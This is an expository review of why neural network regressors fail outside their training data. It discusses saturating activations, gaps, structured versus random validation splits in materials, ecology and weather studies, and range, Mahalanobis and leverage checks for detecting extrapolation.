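A tanh unit's output stays between −1 and 1, and a sigmoid unit's between 0 and 1. Far from the data, each unit is close to one of its limits, so the network's output is nearly constant. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) proved that a tanh or sigmoid network with one input approaches a constant exponentially fast. At an input x above the upper edge b of the training range, the output differs from that constant by at most C·e^(−κ(x − b)), where C and κ are positive constants. They contrast this behaviour with physical laws, which often hold far outside the conditions in which they were first measured.

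C and κ depend on the trained weights, so a builder cannot tell from the result how far out the plateau begins. For example, a tanh unit with an input weight of 0.1 reaches only 76% of its limit when x is a distance of 10 from the unit's centre, and 96% at a distance of 20.

The height of the plateau is also hard to predict. One of Rocha and colleagues' sigmoid networks, trained on x² between −3 and 3, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the target is 9 at both edges. Units that were still rising at the edges kept rising beyond them before they saturated. A real network in the opening example may well settle somewhat above 1.

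Dakhmouche and Gorji suggest more varied building blocks as a partial remedy. They added together sigmoid subnetworks of different depths. Compared with a standard network, this design reduced the mean squared error beyond the training range from 1.172 to 0.082 for a sine function and from 0.218 to 0.149 for a quadratic, but increased it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 for a tanh function. On electricity transformer data, it reduced the error from 15.0 to 11.5 over the shortest forecasting window but only from 12.2 to 12.0 over the longest. A sum of saturating networks also saturates, so the design can only delay the plateau.

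Failures to extrapolate were known long before ReLU became common. Xu and colleagues cite two 1992 papers, one by Barnard and Wessels and the other by Haley and Soloway, in which networks extrapolated simple polynomials badly. In *Representation and Extrapolation in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Browne (2002) trained networks on the identity function, whose output equals its input. Even for this task, how the inputs were represented markedly affected extrapolation.

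A ReLU network's predictions can also level off if it contains layer normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread. If all of a layer's outputs grow by the same factor, the rescaling cancels the growth. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied infinitely wide networks, again in the neural tangent kernel regime. Without layer normalization, the average prediction over random starting weights grows without limit for some training sets, but a single normalization layer anywhere in the network keeps that average bounded for every training set.

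Ziomek and colleagues confirmed the pattern in ordinary networks with two layers of 128 ReLUs, trained on a sine, a straight line and a parabola. The plain networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the normalized ones soon levelled off. A bounded prediction can still be badly wrong, as on the straight line, where the plain network's "explosion" is correct. The bound also grows with the number of training points and may be very loose. Its main use is to prevent extremely large outputs, for example in a controller that sets the voltage of a robot arm.

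### Return to the training mean

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern in networks that process images and text. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions drifted towards a constant. This constant was usually close to the optimal constant solution, their term for the single output with the lowest average training loss. For squared error, that output is the mean of the training targets.

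The proposed mechanism involves the network's features, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Each layer multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix and adds biases. After training, the matrix responds strongly to the few directions in which the features of training inputs lie. The features of an unfamiliar input point partly in other directions, so the product is smaller. The features shrink further with each layer, until the biases, which are the same for every input, determine most of the output.

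Kang and colleagues measured this shrinkage in networks for handwritten digits and small photographs. They also calculated the networks' output with the features in a late layer set to zero, and it was close to the optimal constant. It is less clear why the biases produce that constant. Their theoretical explanation covers a two-class problem, not regression.

There is less evidence for regression than the overall result suggests, because only two of the eight data sets had continuous targets. One contained photographs of skin lesions, with test images from patients in other countries. The other was UTKFace, where the network predicted age from photographs of faces and was tested on blurred ones. Both networks predicted a standard deviation as well as a mean, so neither used plain squared loss. None of the tests used a short list of physical inputs like the engineer's.

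Images deliberately altered to mislead a digit classifier were an exception, producing larger features and moving its output away from the constant. On UTKFace, age predictions approached the constant when faces were blurred but moved away from it under impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image. Predicted age rose with the amount of noise. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles.

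### Why both findings can be right

Xu and colleagues moved the query outwards from the training data, so its coordinates kept growing. Kang and colleagues instead used blurred or noisy photographs, whose pixel values stay in the usual range but form new patterns. Their theory also assumes inputs of limited size.

If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying its input by 1,000 multiplies its output by 1,000. Its output can therefore be near zero for an unfamiliar input of ordinary size and still grow linearly as that input is scaled up.

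Rocha and colleagues also point to normalization layers and bounded outputs, such as probabilities, as reasons why Kang's networks did not diverge. Normalization cannot be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues saw the same shrinking features in networks without it. A regressor with a few physical inputs, ReLU units and no normalization is more likely to extrapolate in straight lines. A return towards the mean is more likely if the inputs are images or other long lists of correlated measurements. Rocha and colleagues consider a return towards the mean more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to question a plausible mid-range value than an absurd one.

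### Gaps and missing combinations

A gap has data on both sides, which limits how far a query can be from the nearest training point, but the data do not determine what a network predicts inside the gap. Suppose the engineer who trained on x² from 0 to 1 also has data from 5 to 6, which puts x = 3 in the middle of a gap. A straight line between the two edges gives 13 at that point. If the network instead extends the slope at each edge until the two lines meet, it predicts 5. A cubic curve that matches the height and slope at both edges gives the true value, 9.

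The straight join is off by 4, as is the straight continuation in the opening example. The two have the same worst-case error at equal distances from the data. Let M be the largest size of the target's second derivative, which measures how sharply the target curves. Across a gap of width h, a straight join is wrong by at most Mh²/8, a bound that Rocha and colleagues also use. A tangent extended a distance s beyond an edge is wrong by at most Ms²/2. The middle of the gap is h/2 from the data, and the two bounds are equal when s = h/2.

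Predictions inside a gap are safer than predictions beyond the edge of the data for two other reasons. A point in a gap is at most h/2 from the data, whereas a point beyond the edge can be any distance away. The straight join across a gap also depends only on the heights at its two ends. An extrapolated line depends on a slope, and any error in that slope causes a prediction error that grows with distance, as in Kumar's settlement example.

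In the engineer's square, the gap in the band is about 0.14 wide, so linear interpolation across it would be wrong by at most 0.0025M. Linear extrapolation from the edge of the band to (0.9, 0.1) could be wrong by about 0.09M, or 37 times as much, even if the network had exactly the right slopes at the edge.

The path a network takes across a gap depends on details of its training. For networks with one input and one wide hidden layer of ReLUs, *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) shows that training produces the curve through the data that bends least, as measured by a weighted average of its squared second derivative. If the weighting is even, this is the cubic curve that gives 9 at x = 3.

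*Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2019) finds that the same kind of network can act either as a cubic spline, which is a smooth chain of cubic curves, or as an adaptive method whose kinks gather at the data points. Changing only the starting weights can switch it from one to the other. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2023) finds that, where the data curve steadily one way, networks with the smallest possible weights overshoot the straight line between data points because they extend the neighbouring linear pieces.

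*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (2021) reports that these smallest-weight networks achieve the best possible error, up to a constant factor, on functions whose slope is bounded. This is reassuring for small gaps, but the guarantee covers how the error falls as data accumulate and does not bound the error in a gap that never fills.

Trained networks can also do worse than these idealized paths. Rocha and colleagues trained 24 ReLU networks on a parabola and compared each network's largest error with that of straight lines joining evenly spaced points on the curve, using the same number of pieces. The network's error was larger in 23 cases. In a more serious example from Kumar, a tanh network fitted ten measurements of a damped oscillation, taken over slightly more than one cycle, but strayed from the true curve between them. The gaps were short, but the function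 bends quickly enough for them to matter.

Most of this theory covers a single input. The corners of the square pose a further problem, because a network trained on the band may have learned almost nothing about how the inputs interact. Suppose the true function is the product x₁x₂, which equals (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4. In the band, the second term is at most 0.2²/4 = 0.01, so a network that used only the sum of the inputs could be accurate to within 0.01 on every run. At (0.9, 0.1), it would predict 0.25 when the true value is 0.09.

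### When networks do extrapolate

Networks can predict accurately far from their data if two conditions hold, which Rocha and colleagues call representability and observability. The network must be able to represent the true function exactly, and the data must be enough to identify it. A ReLU network can represent |x|, which consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, and one trained on an interval around zero predicts the function outside that interval with almost no error. A ReLU network can also represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth, but training data that cover only three of them are not enough to identify the other 47.

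Other activation functions suit other targets. In Xu and colleagues' tests, tanh networks extrapolated a tanh function well if the training range was wide enough. Networks whose units square their input extrapolated quadratics, but only with two layers. With four layers, repeated squaring produces higher powers that are not in the target.

A builder can also supply the structure through the inputs. Xu and colleagues trained networks to predict the velocities of bodies that attract one another by gravity. Given only the masses, positions and velocities, the networks failed on masses and distances outside the training range. They extrapolated much better once the researchers added, for each pair of bodies, the mass times the separation vector divided by the cube of the distance. This quantity can be calculated from the original inputs, but it supplies the nonlinear part of Newton's law, so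 the rest of the task is nearly linear. Adding it made much less difference inside the training range, where a network can approximate the nonlinear part without it.

Aguilar and colleagues show the same effect with a sine function. They trained networks with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units on sin(x) between −π and π and tested them between π and 3π. One version received x itself, and the other received sin x and cos x. They measured the mean absolute error as a percentage of the target's mean absolute value:

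| Model and inputs | Error inside the training range | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Network, x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Network, sin x and cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN, x | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN, sin x and cos x | 0.1% | 0.1% |

TabPFN is a pretrained model that predicts values in a table from example rows, without changing its weights. The new inputs, the sine and cosine of x, help because they have the same values at x and x + 2π. Every test point therefore has the same new inputs as a point inside the training range, so extrapolation in x becomes interpolation in the new inputs. This example is easy because one of the new inputs is the target itself.

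The improvement also depends on the target being periodic. Aguilar and colleagues compared the sine with a polynomial that stays within about 1% of it in the training range but departs from it outside. If the polynomial had been the true function, the network with sine and cosine inputs would have had an error of 99.8% outside the training range instead of 0.3%. The data support one assumption over the other only through differences that noise can easily hide, as they showed in Proposition 1.

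A harder test was to predict the orbital periods of real planets in NASA's exoplanet archive from each planet's distance to its star and the star's mass. The training set contained 1,881 planets less than half the Earth-Sun distance from their stars, and the test set contained 481 planets farther out. Under Kepler's third law, the logarithm of the period is a linear function of the logarithms of the two inputs.

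| Inputs and model | Error on near planets | Error on far planets |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs, network | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| Logarithms, network | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| Logarithms, linear regression | 4.2% | 3.8% |

Logarithms helped the network only slightly. Unlike sines and cosines, they do not bring the far planets into the training range, so the network still has to extrapolate. Linear regression succeeds because it can only extrapolate in a straight line, which is correct here. Its fitted exponents were 1.493 and −0.493, close to Kepler's 1.5 and −0.5. A test on simulated chemical reactions also showed that the right features are not enough unless the model extrapolates from them correctly. Adding the product of two concentrations to the inputs reduced a network's error outside the training range from 24.4% to 16.9%, while linear regression on the same inputs made no error.

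Another approach builds a known equation into the loss. Training a physics-informed neural network penalizes violations of the equation at chosen points, which need no measured targets. Kumar added such a penalty to the network that was inaccurate between its ten measurements of the oscillation. The measurements covered the first 0.36 seconds, and the penalty points covered the first second. The new network followed the true curve throughout that second, including the part with no measurements. After that, where training did not enforce the equation, its predictions drifted, and by two seconds they no longer oscillated.

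Giving a network the wrong structure can make its predictions worse than giving it none. Aguilar and colleagues tested this on artificial functions with several periodic inputs. In one test with four interacting inputs, the RMSE outside the training range was 0.50 to 0.60 when the network received the sines and cosines of only some inputs, compared with 0.35 when it received none. Even with the correct features, the network needed roughly 4ᵈ training points for d periodic inputs, which is about 65,000 for eight.

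In another test, the assumed frequency was 10% too low. Outside the training range, the network's RMSE was 0.258, less than half the 0.554 without periodic features but about 30 times the 0.008 with the correct frequency. Inside the range, its error was 0.004, compared with 0.008 for the network with the correct frequency, so anyone comparing the two on a random split would have chosen the network with the wrong frequency.

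## How much random splits have overstated accuracy

The size of the overstatement in practice cannot be worked out from theory, so researchers measure it by scoring the same kind of model on a random split and a structured split and comparing the errors. The structured-split error is usually higher, but reported results range from well below the random-split error to more than 30 times as high, and the most extreme figures are hard to trust. Some of the models are random forests, not neural networks. Each tree in a forest predicts an average of training targets, so a forest's predictions level off outside its data, while a network's may continue in a straight line. A gap measured on a forest is therefore only a rough guide to the gap for a network.

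### Three causes of a gap

An empty region, near-duplicates in the data, or a change in the relation between the inputs and the target can each cause a gap between the two scores. The engineer's 10,000 runs can illustrate all three.

Suppose first that the data set is really 2,000 distinct runs, each repeated five times with tiny changes to the inputs. If the engineer holds out a fifth of the runs at random, 99.8% of the validation runs have at least one near-copy in the training set, so a network that merely memorizes its training runs will score well. If the engineer instead holds out whole sets of five, the error rises, even though the held-out runs are still surrounded by other training runs.

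Now suppose there are no copies and the engineer holds out the entire upper half of the band. Most of the held-out runs are far from any training run, so the network has to extrapolate, and its error tends to grow with distance from the training runs.

Finally, suppose half of the runs come from an older version of the simulation code, whose outputs are 2 higher at every input, and the network's inputs do not include the version. On a random split, the network learns the midpoint between the two versions and is off by 1 on every run. If the engineer trains on the old version and validates on the new one, the error is 2, even at inputs identical to those in the training set.

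Three checks help to tell these causes apart:

| Check | Near-duplicates | Empty region | Changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one point from each set of copies and repeat the random split | Error rises to about the structured-split level | Error hardly changes | Error hardly changes |
| Sort the held-out points by distance to the nearest training point | Error shows little trend | Error is small near the training data and grows with distance | Error is large even at the smallest distances |
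| Train on more data from outside the held-out group | Error falls as distinct points fill in | Error hardly changes | Error hardly changes, or grows |

An accuracy gap often has more than one of these causes, but separating them helps because they call for different responses. New data from the held-out region can fill an empty region, but if the relation between inputs and output changes there, the model needs the missing input. When the data contain near-duplicates, the model may still be accurate enough for its builder's needs, but the random-split score is wrong for any query that is not a near-copy of a training point.

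### Materials

Witman and Schindler (2024), in *MatFold*, introduced a tool that generates a series of increasingly strict splits for materials data. They tested it on a graph neural network, which represents a crystal as atoms linked to their neighbours. The network predicts the energy needed to remove one atom from a crystal, leaving a vacancy. The data set contained 1,670 of these energies from 250 crystal structures, and the energies had a standard deviation of 3.5 eV.

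Witman and Schindler found that the network's mean absolute error was lowest on a random split. It rose when they held out whole structures, and rose further for whole compositions, chemical systems (sets of elements) and symmetry classes. It was by far the highest when they held out every compound of an element. They intend such models for screening new compositions and chemical systems, so the relevant error is the one on unseen chemical systems. That error was about 1.4 times the random-split error, and the error on unseen elements was about 2.5 times as large as on the random split.

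Near-duplicates explain part of this. Each structure supplies almost seven vacancies on average, and some are nearly identical because a crystal can contain sites that differ by barely more than the comparison software's tolerance. A random split puts some of these sites in training and others in validation.

The effect of adding data fits this explanation. As the training set grew, the random-split error soon levelled off, while the error on unseen structures, compositions and chemical systems kept falling, evidently because new crystals filled in the space between the old ones. The error on unseen elements did not improve, and at times rose slightly, because more data on other elements did not make up for having none on the missing element.

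Witman and Schindler also tested a random forest on 58,332 work functions (the energy needed to pull an electron out of a surface). These came from only 3,716 crystals, about 15 surfaces each, and different surfaces of a crystal can be extremely similar. The forest's mean absolute error was 0.09 eV on a random split. For both the forest and the vacancy network, the expected error varied by a factor of two to three depending on how the data were split.

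Other studies report much larger gaps, but some of these gaps are hard to trust. In *Structure-based out-of-distribution (OOD) materials property prediction*, Omee, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested eight graph networks on three data sets with five kinds of structured split. For one kind, they sorted the materials into 50 clusters and held out each cluster in turn. coGN was then the leading network on a public benchmark for the formation energies of perovskite crystals. Its error was 0.027 eV per unit cell on random splits and 0.81 eV on the held-out clusters, 30 times as much.

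Two other networks, ALIGNN and DeeperGATGNN, predicted the same clusters with errors below 0.04, so the clusters were not that difficult. Three more networks, each with a different design, had errors of 1.46 or 1.47 on the clusters and between 1.45 and 1.52 on all five kinds of split. Omee and colleagues conclude that these three are unsuitable for unfamiliar materials. But such uniform errors could also mean that the networks failed to train properly, in which case the errors don't measure extrapolation.

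For most of the networks, the random-split scores also came from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. DeeperGATGNN is the exception, because Omee and colleagues ran it on both kinds of split themselves. Its error on held-out clusters was about 30% higher than on random splits for shear modulus, a measure of stiffness, and about 76% higher for refractive index. These figures are consistent with MatFold's. Errors varied widely among the 50 clusters, and a few very large ones raised the average.

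In some cases, error was lower on the held-out clusters than on random splits. For shear modulus, the error of CGCNN, the oldest and simplest of the networks, was 35% lower than its leaderboard score.

### Held-out groups that were easy to predict

The largest body of counter-evidence also comes from materials science. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* covers over 700 tests that each held out one group of materials, such as all compounds of an element or all crystals of a symmetry class. The models included two tree ensembles (a random forest and XGBoost) and three kinds of neural network. They predicted formation energy for materials in three databases, which ranged from 76,000 to about a million entries.

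On a random split of the Materials Project database, the graph network ALIGNN had an R² of 0.996. When the researchers held out one element at a time, R² was still above 0.95 in 85% of the tests for ALIGNN and 68% for XGBoost. When they held out crystals by symmetry instead, ALIGNN's R² was above 0.95 for every symmetry class. Even with only about 1,200 structures made from six neighbouring metals, XGBoost had an R² between 0.87 and 0.93 when one of the metals was missing from training, compared with 0.93 on a random split.

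An R² of 0.95 can still mean a large increase in error. If the targets in the two validation sets vary equally, a fall from 0.996 to 0.95 means that the mean squared error is 12.5 times as large and the RMSE about 3.5 times. The increase was probably much smaller in many of the tests, but the 0.95 mark alone cannot rule out a larger relative gap than the one MatFold found for unseen elements.

Most of the tests were easy because the held-out materials resembled the training data. The researchers counted a structure as inside the training domain if training data were dense around it in a two-dimensional map of the model's features. When they held out magnesium, 76% of the magnesium compounds were inside the domain. Another test, which other researchers had used to show that large networks can extrapolate, held out every material with five or more elements. Of those materials, 92% were inside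 the domain, and the network's error on them was lower than on a random validation set.

Elements can resemble one another in this way only if the inputs describe them by properties they share, such as their tendency to attract electrons. The language model in the comparison, LLM-Prop, received text descriptions, in which each element is just a different word. It had a lower mean absolute error than XGBoost on a random split but was the worst model in most tests that held out an element.

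Predictions failed mainly for oxygen, hydrogen and fluorine. When the researchers held out oxygen from one of the databases, 87% of the oxygen compounds were outside the training domain, and R² for those compounds was close to zero. R² was above 0.9 for some of the compounds inside the domain. An empty region should produce this pattern, with good predictions near the training data and poor ones away from it.

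The researchers also conclude that the link between chemistry and energy is very different in the compounds where the models failed. ALIGNN's predicted energies were systematically too high for compounds of hydrogen and oxygen, although they still had correlations of 0.7 and 0.9 with the true values. A second model, trained to correct the errors of an XGBoost model, relied mainly on which elements were present and much less on how the atoms were arranged. But most of these compounds also lie outside the training domain, so it is hard to tell whether the errors come from a different link or from extrapolation. A trend that fails to continue into an empty region would produce the same one-sided errors.

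More data made some of the failures worse. As the training set without hydrogen grew from 10,000 to 1,000,000 structures, ALIGNN's error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold. Its errors were scattered around zero with 1% of the available training data and shifted upwards as the data increased. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to the training domain, but they have not found the root cause.

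Longer training had a similar effect for fluorine. XGBoost's error on fluorine compounds fell for the first 20 rounds of training and then rose, while its error on a random sample of other materials kept falling. Anyone using the random sample to decide when to stop would have trained too long for fluorine compounds. The random split was also a poor guide for choosing a model. The random forest scored worst of the five models on the random split, but best or second best on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen compounds.

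### Molecules with rare properties

In *BOOM*, Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) tested how well 15 models, including a random forest and many kinds of neural network, predict ten properties of small molecules. For each property, they held out the molecules with the rarest values, which mostly lie at the low and high ends of the range, and drew a random test set from the rest. The best model's error was on average three times as large on the rare molecules as on the random ones.

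The gap depended heavily on the property. Here are the R² scores of GotenNet, a network that uses the positions of atoms in three dimensions, and of the random forest:

| Property | GotenNet, random | GotenNet, rare | Forest, random | Forest, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-point vibrational energy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Heat capacity | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Density | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
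| Dipole moment | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Gap between electron energy levels | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The two kinds of score are not strictly comparable, because the score for rare molecules is the average of separate R² values for the low and high ends of the range. Even so, the two models score equally well for heat capacity on a random split, but only the network can predict unusually high or low values. A random forest cannot predict a value beyond the range of its training targets, so it was bound to fail this test. Many of the networks failed similarly, with predictions that flattened out near the edge of the training range.

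This benchmark does not directly measure error in an empty region, because a molecule with a rare property may have a structure much like those in the training set. It better matches a search for the molecule with the highest or lowest value.

Antoniuk and colleagues also found that improvements on a random split may not carry over to rare molecules. They compared three chemistry language models with and without pretraining on large collections of molecules. Pretraining reduced the RMSE on randomly chosen test molecules by 12% to 35% but had almost no effect on the RMSE for rare ones.

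Adding some of the rare molecules to the training set was more effective. It improved the predictions of Chemprop, a graph network, on the remaining rare molecules for seven of eight properties, even when the added molecules made up only about 4% of the data. The exception was the dipole moment, which depends on the molecule's three-dimensional shape. Chemprop's inputs do not include this shape, and more examples could not supply it.

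### Maps

Ecologists have found some of the largest falls in R², mostly with random forests. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) used a forest inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. They averaged the measurements over about 60,000 one-kilometre squares and trained a random forest to predict the mass of vegetation per hectare. The 36 inputs described climate, terrain and the light that the forest reflects to a satellite.

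Random ten-fold cross-validation gave an R² of 0.53 and an RMSE of 56.5 tonnes per hectare. When Ploton and colleagues divided the squares into 44 geographical clusters and held out each cluster in turn, R² fell to 0.14 and the RMSE rose by 37% to 77.5. Predicting the training mean everywhere would have given an RMSE of 82. The model's RMSE was 31% below this baseline in the random test, but only about 5% below it in the spatial test.

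They also measured how R² depends on the distance to the nearest training square. For each of 1,000 test squares, they removed all training squares within a given radius and retrained the model. With no squares removed, R² was 0.50. It fell to about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 km away, and to practically zero beyond 100 km.

Ploton and colleagues found evidence that the original model had learned to infer a square's location and reproduce the vegetation values nearby, which would explain this result without an empty region. A random forest given only each square's coordinates did just as well as the one with 36 inputs, at every distance, and the 36 inputs could predict a square's location with an error of about 25 km. Neighbouring squares therefore acted as near-duplicates, and the inputs themselves had little or no predictive value at that scale. A denser sample of the same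 area would have improved the random-split score without making the model more useful far from the samples.

Global maps have the same weakness, because field samples are often sparse and clustered. Ludwig, Moreno-Martinez and colleagues (2023) re-examined published maps of this kind in *Assessing and improving the transferability of current global spatial prediction models*. Linnenbrink and colleagues report that R² for soil nematode abundance was 0.46 under random cross-validation and 0.19 under spatial cross-validation. For specific leaf area (leaf area relative to mass), the values were 0.62 and 0.30.

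Some of the lost accuracy may be recoverable. *Global maps from local data* (Ludwig, Moreno Martínez and colleagues, 2022), a conference abstract on the same project, reports that keeping only the inputs relevant for spatial prediction made the models much easier to transfer to new regions. Removing the other inputs caused no significant loss of accuracy where samples were dense, so a random split would have given little reason to remove them.

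A model can still be useful despite a spatial gap. *Mapping the density of giant trees in the Amazon* reports that a random forest's RMSE more than doubled, from 4.8 trees per square kilometre in ordinary cross-validation to 10.5 in spatial cross-validation, but the spatial R² was still 0.6. A spatial split can also overstate a map's error, and *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021) rejects the method altogether.

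### Storms and floods withheld from training

Weather networks allow an especially clean test of extrapolation, because researchers can remove the strongest storms from the training data and check whether the network can still forecast them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* with FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather. They trained it on data from 1979 to 2015 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather.

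For one version, they removed every training sample in which the air pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, along with other samples that made up the rest of a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed the same number of other samples at random. They trained each version five times from different starting weights and tested every trained model on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 in category 5, the strongest.

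The full version and the control forecast these storms fairly well, although both tended to underestimate their strength somewhat. The version trained without strong storms failed, with forecasts that barely went below 980 hPa, while real category 5 storms fell below 970 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in the training set, the network predicted that it would weaken. The control had just as little training data, so the missing storms must have caused the failure.

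Yet the three versions had similar accuracy for global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones. The predicted tracks of strong storms were also about as accurate when strong storms were left out of training. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, note that cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, so even a large error in their strength has little effect on a global average.

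The training data did include pressures below 988 hPa outside the tropics, where storms form by a different mechanism. Those examples did not help, so the problem was that the data lacked the combination of low pressure and tropical surroundings, as in the corners of the engineer's square.

Training on strong tropical storms from one ocean did help the model predict those in another. Sun and colleagues trained two more versions, one without strong storms from the western Pacific and one without them from the North Atlantic. Each correctly predicted that the strong storms left out of its training would intensify. For three of the 13 test storms in the western Pacific, the version trained without strong storms from there did about as well as the version trained on all the data. Holding out strong storms from one ocean is therefore a much easier test than holding them out everywhere.

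*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) uses a similar design to test a model that generates the rest of a storm from its first six hours of rain. The model's builders set a boundary for the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity and withheld all 96 storm windows beyond it, including Hurricane Harvey. They rejected a random split as a direct test because it could put storms of similar strength on both sides of the split.

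The evidence for rivers is thinner. *Accelerating HEC-RAS* (2025) describes a neural network that imitates HEC-RAS, a code that simulates rivers. Its builders tested the network on the 2011 Mississippi flood, which was not in the training data, and varied how much of the remaining data it trained on. With the most complete training set, the network could generalize from one major flood to a larger one, but with a smaller set it failed badly. They attribute the failure to the common practice of holding out data for validation. When a data set contains only a few large floods, holding one out can weaken the model being tested.

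### Extremes that networks predicted well

Newer weather networks do much better on extremes than these results might suggest. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared two networks, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, with the main European physics-based forecast for 2022. All three produce an ensemble, a set of possible outcomes. The researchers counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour.

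WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen both forecast heat records better than the physics-based ensemble at every lead time up to five days. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen.

Wessel and colleagues also explain why other researchers had reached the opposite conclusion. Those studies mostly tested networks trained on squared error to give a single forecast. Such forecasts estimate the mean outcome, which is lower than the temperature on most days that turn out to be extreme. Suppose a perfect forecaster knows that tomorrow's temperature will follow a normal distribution with a mean of 30°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the record is 33°C. The record will be broken on about 7% of such days, and the average temperature on those days will be 33.9°C.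 On the record days alone, a forecast of 30°C looks 3.9°C too low, but no other single forecast would have a lower expected squared error across all such days.

The same bias can affect any validation set chosen by target value, including BOOM's, if the inputs do not fully determine the target. The bias cannot explain Sun and colleagues' result, because they compared different versions of a network on the same storms.

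The results for heat and for withheld cyclones are compatible. A temperature can be a record for one place, month and hour and still be common nearby or a few weeks later in the year, so the training data may have included many similar situations. Wessel and colleagues compared the networks with a physics-based forecast, not with the networks' accuracy on ordinary days. A network can therefore be more accurate than the physics-based forecast on extremes and still have a larger error on them than its average score suggests.

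Cyclone forecasts show similarly mixed results. Chalumeau and colleagues evaluated three recent networks, trained with strong storms left in the data, on 178 cyclones. The best network, FGN, predicted storm position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. But FGN and another network, GenCast, underestimated the strongest winds over most of the forecast period, while the physics-based ensemble was closer to the reference.

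This error may come from the training targets, since ERA5 itself underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. Both networks had some further training on more accurate data, but their wind speeds remained close to ERA5's. A random split of ERA5 would not reveal this bias either, because the validation winds would also be too weak.

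## Checking ranges, leverage and convex hulls

Whether a query lies in an empty region depends only on the inputs, so a model builder can often check this without running another simulation. Chemists use the term "applicability domain" for the set of inputs on which they assume a model's measured accuracy holds. According to *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012), defining this domain is one of five principles the OECD adopted in 2004 for QSAR models, which predict a chemical's behaviour from its structure. The methods that need the least computation compare a query with the overall outline of the training data.

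### Ranges

A range check needs only two numbers per input, the smallest and largest values in the training set. A query fails if any of its inputs lies outside those limits. The check is worth running on every query because it takes almost no computation and catches large mistakes, such as a pressure entered in the wrong unit. But both of the engineer's queries pass it, as does almost every other point in the empty parts of the square.

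Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, consider range limits practical when the data come from a dense, regular grid of simulations. But some simulations fail, and industrial plant records usually do not fill the box that the ranges describe.

Rotating the axes first improves the range check and takes little computation. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the data vary most, and the builder then checks the range along each of them. In the engineer's data, these directions are the sum and the difference of the two inputs. The corner query (0.9, 0.1) now fails the check, because its inputs differ by 0.8, while the inputs of every run differ by less than 0.2. The gap query (0.5, 0.5) still passes, because its sum of 1 is in the middle of the range of sums.

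### Leverage and Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance is the distance from a query to the mean of the training inputs, in standard deviations, with an allowance for correlation between the inputs. For a query q it is the square root of

D² = (q − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (q − x̄),

where x̄ is the mean of the training inputs and S is their covariance matrix. Statisticians also call D² Hotelling's T².

In the engineer's data, the sum of the inputs has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.554, and the difference has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1118. The two are uncorrelated, so the formula reduces to

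D² = [(x₁ + x₂ − 1)/0.554]² + [(x₁ − x₂)/0.1118]².

For the corner query, the first term is zero and the second is (0.8/0.1118)², so D is about 7.2. No run in the band can have a D above about 2.3. The gap query is at the mean, so its D is zero.

Leverage comes from linear regression. Let X be a table with one row per training point, containing a 1 followed by the inputs, and let z be the same kind of row for the query. The leverage of the query is

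h = zᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ z = 1/n + D²/(n − 1),

where n is the number of training points. In a linear model, the variance of the prediction due to noise in the training targets is h times the variance of that noise. A neural network has no such simple relation, so for a network the leverage of the raw inputs is only another measure of distance from the mean.

Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt (2022), in *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles*, describe three cut-offs. A builder can treat a query as extrapolation if:

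- its leverage is more than two or three times the average training leverage, which is p/n, where p is the number of columns in X;
- its leverage is above the largest training leverage;
- its T² is more than three standard deviations above the mean T² of the training points.

The statistics program JMP uses default multipliers of three, one and three, according to its *Statistical Details for Extrapolation Control Metrics* (2025). Some formulas give the first cut-off as 3(p + 1)/n, where p is the number of inputs and the added one is for the constant. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS* uses this version together with a range check.

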